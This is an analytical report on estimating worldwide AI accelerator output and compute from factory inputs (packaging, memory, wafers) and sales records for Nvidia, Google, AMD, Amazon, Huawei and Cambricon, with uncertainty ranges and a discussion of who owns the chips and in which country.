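These shares determine how useful each input is for setting an upper limit on chip production. If the four designers had obtained every CoWoS wafer, they could have made about 15% more chips than they did, whereas with every logic wafer they could have made ten times as many. The table shows how many Blackwell chips could have been made from what was left over of each input in 2025, using B200 memory and the same yields and memory price as above.

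| Input | Used by the four designers | World supply left over | Blackwell chips the remainder could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 90% | $3.5 billion | 1.1 million |
| CoWoS packaging | 87% | 84,000 wafers | 1.2 million |
| Advanced logic | 10% | 3.4 million wafers | 65 million |

One percent of the logic supply is about 38,000 wafers, enough for some 720,000 Blackwell chips, or a tenth of the four designers' output. The price assumption alone makes the wafer total uncertain by about 10%, which is roughly equal to everything the four designers produced in 2025. Logic wafers are therefore almost useless for checking whether someone has made more AI chips than they admit. Packaging and memory are much better, because few other products use them.

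The tighter limit has shifted from packaging to memory. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, but their share fell to about 85% after TSMC expanded. Their share of HBM rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97% at the end of 2025, as Nvidia moved to chips with more memory. Logic may also become more informative, because Epoch AI expects AI to take a larger share of advanced wafers as chips such as Nvidia's Rubin move to the 3-nanometer process (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026).

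Leftover supply can be evidence of purchases by untracked buyers. In the last quarter of 2024, $2.65 billion of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), or 36% of the market, did not go to any chip designer that Epoch AI tracks. US restrictions on HBM sales to China took effect at the end of that December, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that month. At 16 gigabytes a stack and $12 to $15 a gigabyte, those stacks would be worth $1.3 to $1.7 billion, more than half of the unexplained amount. The unexplained share fell to 15% the next quarter.

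The method worked in this case because Chinese companies were stockpiling on a huge scale and analysts knew from other reports where to look. An ordinary remainder is much harder to interpret because it combines purchases by other chip designers, idle capacity, suppliers' stocks and errors in the model. Epoch AI warns against reading it as a precise estimate of spare capacity.

### Lags and unsold chips

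Factories use the components weeks before the finished chip is sold. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC completes the logic wafer about 10 weeks before the sale, and that the die and memory enter packaging about 8 weeks before. A quarter has 13 weeks, so Epoch AI assigns ten thirteenths of the logic wafers for a quarter's sales to the previous quarter. For packaging and memory, it assigns two thirds to the previous quarter.

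Unsold chips have to be counted separately, from the company's inventory. At the end of January 2026 Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, including $8.8 billion each of finished and unfinished products. Accounting rules value inventory at what it cost to make, so Epoch AI takes the 70 to 80% of the value that it attributes to GPUs and divides it by its estimate of each chip's production cost. It also has to guess how far along the unfinished chips are, and assumes that 70% have already reached packaging.

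Export controls provided a test of these cost estimates. After the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 inventory. Dividing that by Epoch AI's estimated production cost per chip gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which implies a cost of roughly $2,700 to $3,200 each. The chip count matches independent reports of how many were stranded. This supports the estimate of the total cost but not of each component, since a wafer price that is too high and a memory price that is too low could cancel out. The test also covers only a Hopper chip, whose packaging Epoch AI understands better than Blackwell's.

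Unsold chips can make up a large part of production. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese buyers awaiting export approval. A count based on 2025 revenue would miss all of them.

Annual totals are more certain than quarterly ones, mainly because nobody outside the company knows in which quarter it made such chips. For example, Nvidia had bought but not yet used HBM worth about $1.4 billion on Epoch AI's assumptions. The model places 30% of those purchases in the third quarter of 2025 and 70% in the fourth. Reversing the split would move nearly $600 million out of the fourth quarter, about 5% of the world's supply in those three months, and leave the annual total unchanged. Epoch AI runs its model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. In some runs the four designers use more CoWoS than was supplied, which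 is impossible in reality. This almost never happens for 2025 as a whole, but it happens in a meaningful share of runs for the first quarter alone.

Annual figures are still sensitive to the lag, because chips made near the end of December can be counted in either year. With packaging capacity nearly doubling in a year, a four-week error in the lag changes the annual total by about 5%. Epoch AI has used logic lags of 10, 12 and 16 weeks in different documents. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which used the 16-week lag and simpler assumptions about inventory, put the four designers' share of 2025 logic at about 12% instead of 10%, and their share of packaging at over 90% instead of 87%.

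### Chinese factories: wafers and yield

Most of Huawei's recent chips either come from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, or use dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC in breach of export controls. Outsiders have to estimate almost every number in the formulas.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) for SemiAnalysis, is the most detailed account. They put SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometer and more advanced wafers at 45,000 a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call these figures conservative. SMIC also uses this capacity for phone processors and for other companies' AI chips. Huawei is also building its own factories, whose output is even less certain.

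Yield has a large effect because Ascend dies are big. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of good dies shrinks exponentially with die area. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70% of the dies for a 137-square-millimeter Huawei phone chip worked, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies usable.

The same calculation explains Huawei's move to smaller dies. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, uses two dies of about 665 square millimeters, and on these assumptions 18% of them would work. The Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 square millimeters, of which 35% would work. A wafer holds about 77 of the larger dies, yielding 14 good ones, or about 137 of the smaller dies, yielding 48. An estimator who applied the 910C's figures to Ascend 950 wafers would count less than a third of the good dies.

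A count from wafers alone is therefore very imprecise. Patel and colleagues write that SMIC could supply Huawei's needs with at most 20,000 wafers a month. A year's wafers at that rate would hold 18 million of the 910C's dies. A yield of 18% would give enough working dies for 1.6 million finished chips, and a yield of 50% enough for 4.6 million. Patel and colleagues also write that 20,000 wafers could yield millions of dies a month, but this cannot be right, because 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.5 million dies of this size even if none fail. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* gives the claim as several million chips a year, which fits the arithmetic.

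Timing also adds more uncertainty in China than in Taiwan. JP Morgan, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. If so, wafers that SMIC starts after April don't become finished chips until the following year.

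### Dies from TSMC

Counting wafers at SMIC would have been little help in estimating Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a shell company, Sophgo. The two figures are compatible. At 77 dies per wafer, 2.9 million dies take at least 38,000 wafers, which implies a price of at most about $13,000 per wafer. That price is plausible for a process one generation older than the 5-nanometer process, whose wafers Epoch AI prices at $17,500.

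Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs with two dies each. Together these chips contain 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. Even if a fifth of all packages had failed, the dies from TSMC could have supplied every Ascend Huawei shipped in those two years. SMIC was also making Ascend dies at the time, so Huawei probably had more dies than it could use, but it was short of memory.

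### The memory stock

Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so this was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign stock to run out by the end of 2025. China's own supplier, CXMT, had only begun to produce HBM.

Epoch AI used the same 13 million stacks and concluded that Huawei would have some left after 2025. Epoch assumes 16 gigabytes per stack and gives Huawei 80% of the total, or 166 million gigabytes. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 gigabytes each. At a packaging yield of 80%, those chips used up 122 million gigabytes. The remaining 45 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

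This remainder is a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers. The stock supports 150,000 more chips if the packaging yield is 70% and 410,000 more if it is 90%. Changing Huawei's share of the stock by ten percentage points has the same effect.

Smuggled memory is even harder to count. Patel and colleagues traced some of it to two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, which supplied HBM to China attached to non-working chips. Epoch AI estimates the amount by treating the unusual part of the distributors' revenue as HBM sales at $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed this route had closed but thought there could be others.

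The estimate for Chinese-made HBM depends mostly on how quickly CXMT expands. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the accelerator, so only wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026 count towards 2026 output. If production grows steadily, that is roughly 90,000 to 110,000 wafers, compared with 360,000 if CXMT made 30,000 a month all year. Epoch AI says that accounting for both the gradual expansion and the five-month delay cuts its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

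### Why estimates of Huawei's output disagree

The Commerce Department's figure for 2025 is 200,000 Ascends, and Patel and colleagues' is 805,000. The department may have left out chips that contain the dies from TSMC, which would explain much of the gap. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cited a reported production target of 400,000.

Some sources also count dies, and each 910C contains two. 3DTested cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that Huawei could build as many as 1.2 million 910B dies in the last quarter of 2025, which is more than its finished chips for the whole year. Huawei's reported projections for 2025 and 2026 include dies already in its inventory and depend on its own yield forecasts, according to IEEE ComSoc. Adding such a projection to an estimate of the die stock would count the dies in inventory twice.

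Epoch AI now puts Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000, nearly the same as Patel and colleagues' figure. This is weak confirmation, because Epoch AI builds its Huawei figures from analysts' estimates.

The forecasts for 2026 look much further apart. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascends, or 880,000 H100e, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship the same number. A year earlier, Patel and colleagues had forecast about 300,000 for 2026 if no more foreign HBM reached China. Sorting the chips by their memory shows where the difference comes from.

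| Memory | Epoch AI's 2026 estimate | Patel and colleagues' 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| HBM made in China | 240,000 | 250,000–300,000 |
| Foreign HBM stock, including HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | none left |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | left out |
| Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | left out |
| **Total** | **1.5 million** | **250,000–300,000** |

The two forecasts nearly agree on chips with Chinese HBM, the only category both cover, though both rely on SemiAnalysis for CXMT's capacity. Half of Epoch AI's total comes from the Ascend 950PR, which appears to use cheaper, slower memory. Patel and colleagues had considered such memory and judged it unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei partly avoided this limitation by designing the 950PR for reading prompts, which depends less on memory speed. A ceiling on chip production based on HBM supply holds only while chipmakers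 need HBM, and in this case it would have missed 750,000 chips.

Other Chinese designers compete with Huawei for wafers and memory. Bloomberg's sources, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void*, say that Cambricon wants to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026, up from an expected 142,000 in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM. By its figures, the remaining quarter would be enough for about 70,000 chips with as much memory as Huawei's. To reach its target, Cambricon would need a large stock of foreign HBM, other kinds of memory or some of Huawei's share. Adding Cambricon's target to Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei would therefore probably overstate China's total.

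### How uncertain factory counts are

The ranges in the table come from the calculations and published estimates above. Most show how the estimate changes when one or two inputs vary, and none is a 90% interval.

| Quantity | Range | Uncertainty factor |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's CoWoS capacity, 2025 | 600,000–690,000 wafers | 1.15 |
| Nvidia packages, 2025, all Blackwell | 4.8–6.1 million | 1.3 |
| 910Cs that Huawei's leftover HBM could support | 150,000–410,000 | 2.7 |
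| 910Cs from 20,000 SMIC wafers a month | 1.6–4.6 million a year | 2.8 |
| Published estimates of Ascend output, 2025 | 200,000–805,000 | 4.0 |

For chips made at TSMC, an uncertainty factor of about 1.5 is reasonable for a full year. Uncertainty about capacity and yield gives a factor of 1.3, and not knowing whether Hoppers took up 10% or 30% of Nvidia's wafers raises it to 1.5. This assumes the figure for Nvidia's share of packaging is right. The outside estimates agree with that figure to within a few percent for 2024, but they differ by up to 40% for a designer like Google.

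For Chinese-made chips the factor is about 3, whether the count starts from wafers or from memory. It rises to 4 when it is unclear whether a source's figure includes dies from TSMC. Company reports and analysts' shipment figures narrow the range. ChinaTalk uses them to estimate that Chinese companies have supplied accelerators totaling 904,000 H100e so far, with a 90% interval of 560,000 to 1.1 million, a factor of 2. Part of that range comes from converting the chips into H100e. Epoch AI's intervals for the number of Ascends shipped are narrower for most quarters, but it labels them "relatively unprincipled" because it has no revenue figures to base them on.

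## Counting finished chips from sales records

Sales records show how many accelerators customers bought, rather than how many the industry could have made from its factory inputs. Chip designers seldom publish the number of chips they sell, but listed companies publish their revenue, and dividing revenue by the average price per chip gives the number sold. Epoch AI uses this method for Nvidia and AMD in its chip sales model. For Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, it has to use other evidence, some of it much weaker.

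### From Nvidia's revenue to a chip count

Nvidia reports its data center revenue every quarter and divides it into compute (GPUs and servers) and networking (switches and cables). Epoch AI starts from the compute revenue and works out the sales of each GPU model separately:

**chips sold = compute revenue × hardware share × the model's share of hardware revenue ÷ average price**

Nvidia also books software and cloud rental as compute revenue, so the estimate counts only the hardware share, which Epoch AI puts at 95 to 99%. Nvidia does not publish each chip model's share of sales, but its executives say a good deal about the mix on earnings calls. Prices come from press reports, analysts and occasional remarks by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

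For example, Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025, which ended on January 26, 2025. A hardware share of 97% leaves $99.2 billion. Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the last quarter, when the B200 first shipped in volume. The H20, its chip for China, brought in about 13% of the total. The H100 and H200, which Epoch AI counts together because Nvidia never reports their sales separately, account for the rest. The central column of the table uses the geometric mean of each price range.

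| Chip | Revenue | Price range | Chips at the top price | Central | Chips at the bottom price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion | $25,000–32,000 | 2.35 million | 2.67 million | 3.01 million |
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $10,000–15,000 | 0.86 million | 1.06 million | 1.29 million |
| B200 | $11.0 billion | $33,000–42,000 | 0.26 million | 0.30 million | 0.33 million |
| **Total** | **$99.2 billion** | | **3.5 million** | **4.0 million** | **4.6 million** |

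The uncertainty factor for the total is 1.3. Epoch AI instead propagates the ranges by repeated random sampling, as in its component model, and reports the median with the 5th and 95th percentiles. Its table for calendar 2024, which ends almost four weeks before Nvidia's fiscal year, lists 2.67 million H100s and H200s, 960,000 H20s and 200,000 B200s. The B200 figure is lower than the fiscal-year figure mainly because it excludes Blackwell sales in January 2025.

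An error in the product mix can move the chip count and the computing power in opposite directions. If the H20's share of revenue were 18% instead of 13%, with smaller shares for the H100 and H200, the number of chips would be about 6% higher because H20s are cheaper, but the total in H100e would be about 3% lower because they are slower.

"Average price" in the formula is Nvidia's compute revenue per GPU. This is higher than the price of a GPU alone because Nvidia sells some GPUs inside complete servers. By one estimate, an eight-GPU H100 server costs 38% more than its GPUs. But Dell, Supermicro and other companies assemble most servers, so Epoch AI thinks server parts other than GPUs made up less than 10% of Nvidia's data center revenue. Epoch AI sets its price ranges slightly high to account for these parts. For example, the H100 reportedly sold for $20,000 to $25,000 by late 2024, and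 the range in the table starts at $25,000.

### The test against Nvidia's own figures

In late 2025 Huang disclosed that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding China. According to small print on his slide, the Blackwell figure counts the two dies in each package separately, so it represents 3 million GPUs in the usual sense. The table compares these numbers with Epoch AI's model, counting each Blackwell GPU as 2.5 H100e.

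| | Model | Disclosed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper GPUs | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell GPUs | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| All chips | 6.8 million | 7 million | −2% |
| Computing power | 10.7 million H100e | 11.5 million H100e | −7% |

The undercount of Blackwells and the overcount of Hoppers nearly cancel in the total number of chips, but they cancel less in total computing power because each Blackwell has two and a half times the computing power of a Hopper.

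The Hopper figure is not a fully independent test. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the team found a bug that had made the model use higher prices than intended. Fixing the bug raised the Hopper count above the number Nvidia disclosed, so the team raised its price assumptions, which left the total almost unchanged.

Even so, the model assigns about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper, while Huang gave $100 billion. He may have rounded, and server parts, software and a cheaper data center GPU called the L40 may account for some of the difference. The L40 can't explain much of it, since one analyst expected only $2 to 3 billion in L40 sales in 2023. At the $25,000 per chip that Huang's figures imply, $126 billion would mean 5 million Hoppers, a much worse fit than 4.3 million.

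The Blackwell gap is harder to explain. Server revenue would make the model's count too high, but its Blackwell count is too low. Rounding doesn't explain the gap either, because 2.54 million packages contain about 5.1 million dies, which would round to 5 million, not 6 million. Epoch AI may have credited Hopper with revenue that belonged to Blackwell, but that would explain only part of the gap of 460,000, because the 300,000 surplus Hoppers represent roughly $8 billion, enough for a little over 200,000 Blackwells.

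The remaining possibility is that the average price was lower than Epoch AI assumes. At its central prices, its 2.54 million Blackwells correspond to about $100 billion in revenue, or $39,000 each. Spreading the same revenue over 3 million chips gives $33,000 each, at the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the B200 and below its range for the B300. That price is plausible, since analysts at the bank HSBC put the GB200 at $30,000 to $35,000 per GPU, and Huang said in 2024 that a B200 would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Sales of standalone chips could also have lowered the average, because they cost less and Epoch AI prices every Blackwell as part of a GB200 or GB300 system. Standalone chips are also rated about 10% slower, so the shortfall in computing power would be smaller than the table shows.

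The model's intervals were too narrow for Blackwell. Even if every quarter had reached its 95th percentile in Epoch AI's table, the total would have been 2.97 million chips, just short of the disclosed number.

### Google and AMD: revenue with more steps

Google does not sell most of its TPUs, but it buys them from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips, so the purchases appear in Broadcom's revenue. In its fiscal 2024, Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors, and its executives said that 65 to 70% of such revenue came from custom accelerators, or about $8 to 8.5 billion. Because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board, Meta disclosed its spending with Broadcom, which was $987 million. Subtracting that leaves $7 to 7.5 billion in spending by Google. Epoch AI estimates about $12 billion for 2025.

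Google's price per chip is not public, so Epoch AI adds up the cost of the dies, memory, packaging and other parts and then applies Broadcom's profit margin:

**price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)**

Plausible margins range from 50% to 65%. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,000 at a 50% margin and about $2,860 at 65%, so the margin alone makes the price uncertain by a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI's median price for the seventh-generation TPU is $12,000. The Information reported the same price, but one semiconductor research firm estimated $8,000.

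The mix of TPU generations affects the result even more than the margin does. At Epoch AI's prices, a billion dollars buys 370,000 of the older v5e chips, which provide 74,000 H100e of computing power, or 244,000 of the newer v6e, which provide 226,000. In January 2026 Epoch AI concluded, partly on experts' advice, that Google moves to each new generation faster than Epoch AI had assumed. It reports that this revision, together with lower margins, raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36%, but its estimates of the number of chips and their cost by only 5% and 3%.

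Isolating Google's share has become harder since then. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* says Broadcom expects $21.7 billion of AI semiconductor revenue in a single quarter, more than in all of its fiscal 2025. Shipments of Meta's custom chips are growing too, and according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom has started shipping OpenAI's first chip. An estimator who could once subtract one small, disclosed customer now has to subtract several large ones, and some TPUs go to Anthropic, possibly at a different price.

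AMD reports revenue from its Instinct GPUs and its server processors as a single figure. It said that Instinct sales exceeded $5 billion in 2024, so the total for that year is fairly well known. For 2025, Epoch AI has to guess the GPUs' share of data center revenue, and its range for the second quarter is 25 to 40%. Prices are also uncertain. The range for the MI325X is $10,000 to $20,000, because AMD reportedly gave large customers discounts when demand was weak.

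### Amazon: one disclosure and two campuses

You et al. estimated a total of 2 to 3 million Trainium2 chips, with 2.5 million as the central figure. They assumed that two campuses held 1.3 million chips and that these were about half of the total.

In February 2026 Amazon told investors that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". The central estimate had been 1.8 times that number, and even the bottom of the range was well above it. Both assumptions were wrong. Epoch AI now estimates that the two campuses held about 1.03 million chips at the end of 2025, which would be nearly three quarters of the total. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 1.1 to 1.4 million for 2025 had looked too low but turned out to be about right, since Epoch AI now assigns 1.1 million of the chips to that year and 300,000 to 2024.

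In Amazon's statement, "landed" could mean delivered or already running, and the number appears to be for early February rather than the end of December. These uncertainties shift the estimate in opposite directions, and Epoch AI suggests an error of perhaps 10% either way.

Epoch AI says it is least confident in its Trainium estimates, because they rely on indirect evidence and few analysts cover the chip. Those reasons fit its old method better than its current one, which uses a Trainium2 total from Amazon. Epoch AI still has little evidence about when Amazon received those chips, or about Amazon's other chips. Amazon may have received between 200,000 and a million older Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024, though each has about 30% of a Trainium2's rated speed. Epoch AI's model leaves out the newer Trainium3, for which Morgan Stanley had forecast about 180,000 units in 2025.

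### Huawei and Cambricon

For Huawei's Ascend chips, Epoch AI can only combine analysts' shipment estimates. Most analysts estimate that Huawei shipped 400,000 to 450,000 910B chips in 2024, though the Financial Times reported only 200,000. For 2025, they disagree most about the mix of 910Bs and faster 910Cs. SemiAnalysis estimates 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs, while the research firm Bernstein estimates 350,000 of each. Bernstein's total is only 13% lower by number of chips, but a 910B counts as 0.34 H100e and a 910C as 0.77. Measured in H100e, Bernstein's total is 30% lower, at about 390,000 compared with 555,000.

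Epoch AI's 90% interval for 2025, 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, excludes Bernstein's figure. Epoch AI prefers SemiAnalysis because that firm publishes far more detail and specializes in semiconductors. The choice is reasonable, but it means the interval measures the uncertainty around SemiAnalysis's account alone.

Cambricon is much smaller and much better documented. According to its annual report, it made 127,673 units in 2025 and sold 117,436. Those totals include small chips for devices outside data centers, so Epoch AI subtracts them. It estimates their price at about 471 yuan ($65) each by dividing their 2024 revenue by its estimate of how many Cambricon sold that year. At that price, their 2025 revenue of 3.39 million yuan corresponds to about 7,200 chips. That leaves sales of roughly 110,000 for the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's data center accelerator, well short of the 142,000 accelerators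 expected for the year.

Two checks support the estimate. Even if Cambricon had sold twice as many small chips, the Siyuan count would fall by only 7%. The average price also works out to about 58,800 yuan, just under the market price of 60,000 to 80,000 yuan that the press reported in September 2025. The lower price is consistent with big customers getting discounts.

The Siyuan 590's speed is less certain than the number sold. Epoch AI uses a reported 8-bit rating of 512 trillion operations per second, or 0.26 H100e. Other reports give 345 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the 8-bit rate is twice that, as it is for most chips, each Siyuan 590 counts as 0.35 H100e.

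### Chips made, sold and running

Cambricon's report also provides direct evidence of inventory. In 2025, the company made about 10,200 more units than it sold, equal to 8% of its output.

For Nvidia the gap can be far larger. It reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, which is about the number of H100s and H200s combined that Epoch AI estimates it sold outside China from January to October of that year. Nvidia's accounts are consistent with a stock that large. If each chip cost $3,000 to $4,000 to make, a guess based on the H20 write-off, the stock would be worth $2.1 to $2.8 billion, well within the $8.8 billion of finished products that Nvidia held in January 2026.

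These unsold chips would add only 3.5% to the world's stock at the end of 2025, but if all of them went to China, they would raise ChinaTalk's estimate of the country's compute by a quarter. An estimator who adds a factory count for one year to a sales count for the next could also count them twice.

Sales figures can also include chips that are not yet in use. Nvidia may record revenue when it sells GPUs to a server maker, before any data center has received them. Installation then takes time. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months after delivery to start earning revenue from the hardware, though by late 2025 it needed only weeks. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if chips start running one quarter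 after their sale, or about 12 million if they start two quarters after. The length of this delay affects the estimate of compute in use more than any of the price ranges above.

### The world total and its growth

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave the first total from this model, more than 15 million H100e, with chips rated at over 10 gigawatts. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates it to January 8, 2026. It did not cover all of 2025, because Nvidia's latest accounts at the time ended in October. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments for the full fourth quarter:

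| Designer | H100e shipped, fourth quarter of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 66% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

The full quarter explains most of the increase from 15 to 20 million H100e. According to Epoch AI, the number of chips sold by then was also about 20 million. The two figures match because slower chips, such as older TPUs and H20s, happen to offset the faster Blackwells, so the average chip was equivalent to about one H100.

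Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, with the Amazon figures corrected, add up to about 12 million H100e by mid-2025. 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold over the following year, which puts the stock at roughly 31 million H100e by mid-2026. Sales have kept rising since. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* (updated November 2026), Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e and twice the computing power it shipped the quarter before.

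In January 2026, Epoch AI fitted a single trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The later figure of 2.5 times a year is lower because it covers only the period since 2024. It leaves out 2023, when, according to Epoch AI, quarterly additions grew about sixfold as Nvidia's H100 arrived. After two years, the higher rate would lead to 1.7 times as many new chips, measured in H100e, as the lower one. The lower rate is the better guide to current growth. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had brought in no revenue by July 2026.

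These totals leave out several designers of AI chips, including Meta, Microsoft, Intel, Cerebras and Groq. Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, but most are probably early versions with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Epoch AI thinks the missing designers together account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute, partly because they use so little of the available memory and packaging.

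### Uncertainty by designer

For Nvidia, Google and AMD, the low end of each range below is the sum of the 5th percentiles for each chip in Epoch AI's table, and the high end is the sum of the 95th percentiles. These ranges are somewhat too wide if the errors for different chips are independent. Huawei's range starts from Bernstein's lower figure, Amazon's includes the uncertainty about older chips, and Cambricon's reflects only the two speed ratings.

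| Designer | Quantity | Range (H100e) | Uncertainty factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | Siyuan 590s sold in 2025 | 29,000–38,000 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia | Sales, third quarter of 2025 | 2.0–2.8 million | 1.4 |
| Amazon | Total through 2025, without Trainium3 | 0.9–1.2 million | 1.4 |
| Huawei | Shipments in 2025 | 390,000–620,000 | 1.6 |
| Google | Purchases, third quarter of 2025 | 580,000–1.0 million | 1.8 |
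| AMD | Sales, third quarter of 2025 | 130,000–290,000 | 2.2 |

The estimate for Amazon was uncertain by a factor of about 2 when the campuses were the only evidence. The uncertainty will grow again as Trainium3 replaces Trainium2, unless Amazon discloses another total.

Nvidia's share is so large that the uncertainty in its shipments largely determines the uncertainty in the world total. A 10% error in its fourth-quarter shipments would be larger than either Amazon's or AMD's total shipments that quarter. The low and high estimates for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Huawei in the third quarter of 2025 add up to 2.8 and 4.3 million H100e, which differ by a factor of 1.5. Applying the same factor to the stock in mid-2026 gives a range of about 25 to 38 million H100e sold, some of it not yet running.

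## Tracing chips to owners and countries

Nvidia earns the same revenue from a chip whether it ends up in Texas or Shenzhen, so an estimate of world sales can be accurate even if nobody knows where many of the chips went. Epoch AI's 90% range for chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 1.3 million H100e wide. That is less than 7% of the world's stock at the time, but more than all the compute Chinese companies had acquired through official channels, which Epoch AI puts at just over 5%.

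Even Nvidia has to estimate who ends up with its chips, because it often sells them to server makers and distributors. According to Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026, cited by Epoch AI, about 20% of its revenue came from customers headquartered in Taiwan. Nvidia attributed 76% of its data center revenue from those customers to end customers in the United States and Europe. If nearly all the Taiwanese revenue was for data centers, about 5% of Nvidia's total revenue came from sales through Taiwanese companies to end customers outside the United States and Europe.

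### Buyer, owner, operator, user and country

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, rents AI chips from Oracle. ChinaTalk includes a ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, in its estimate of the chips China can use remotely. In such arrangements, every party can come from a different country. For example, a Taiwanese server maker might buy GPUs from Nvidia and build them into servers for a US cloud company. The cloud company might then install them in a Malaysian data center run by a Singaporean company and rent them to a Chinese AI developer.

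| Role | Who | Country | Where the chips would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Server maker | Taiwan | Nvidia's revenue by customer headquarters |
| Owner | Cloud company | United States | Estimates of company holdings |
| Operator | Data center company | Singapore | The operator's reports of its capacity |
| User | AI developer | China | Estimates of developers' compute |
| Location | | Malaysia | Customs records and satellite images |

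A ranking of countries by compute could credit these chips to any of the five. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), for example, ranks countries by where their clusters are located, but warns that customers elsewhere can use many of those systems over the internet. The difference is large for China, which gets about a fifth of its compute from chips rented abroad, according to an estimate in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

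Adding up companies' own capacity figures can count the same chip several times. Microsoft rents some of its compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers. If Microsoft rented a chip from CoreWeave and rented it out to OpenAI, all three companies could include it in their capacity.

Ownership can be unclear. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, one of the AI developer xAI's two large data centers. Epoch AI still assigns all of the data center's chips to xAI because it wants to show who controls compute, not whose balance sheet it is on. Companies also pledge chips as collateral for loans, so a default could change the owner without a sale.

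### Assigning chips to owners

Epoch AI's AI Chip Owners explorer starts from its estimates of total sales and divides them among the largest customers. Most of the work concerns Nvidia, whose biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest fleets of data centers: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. For each of them the calculation is:

**chips bought = Nvidia chips sold outside China × share of data center revenue × discount factor**

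Nvidia doesn't publish how much of its revenue comes from each customer, so Epoch AI estimates it. Epoch AI starts with the combined revenue from the largest customers, which Nvidia's executives give on earnings calls, and divides it among them using analysts' estimates. It then checks the results against the companies' capital spending.

The executives' statements are easy to misread because they cover different groups of companies. For most of 2025, the executives said that "large cloud service providers" made up about half of data center revenue. Epoch AI takes this to mean Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but not Meta, which has no cloud business. For the quarter ending in January 2026, they said that "hyperscalers", a group that included Meta, made up slightly over half. By Epoch AI's figures, the five companies' combined share fell from over 60% to 53% between these statements,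 though both reported a share of about half.

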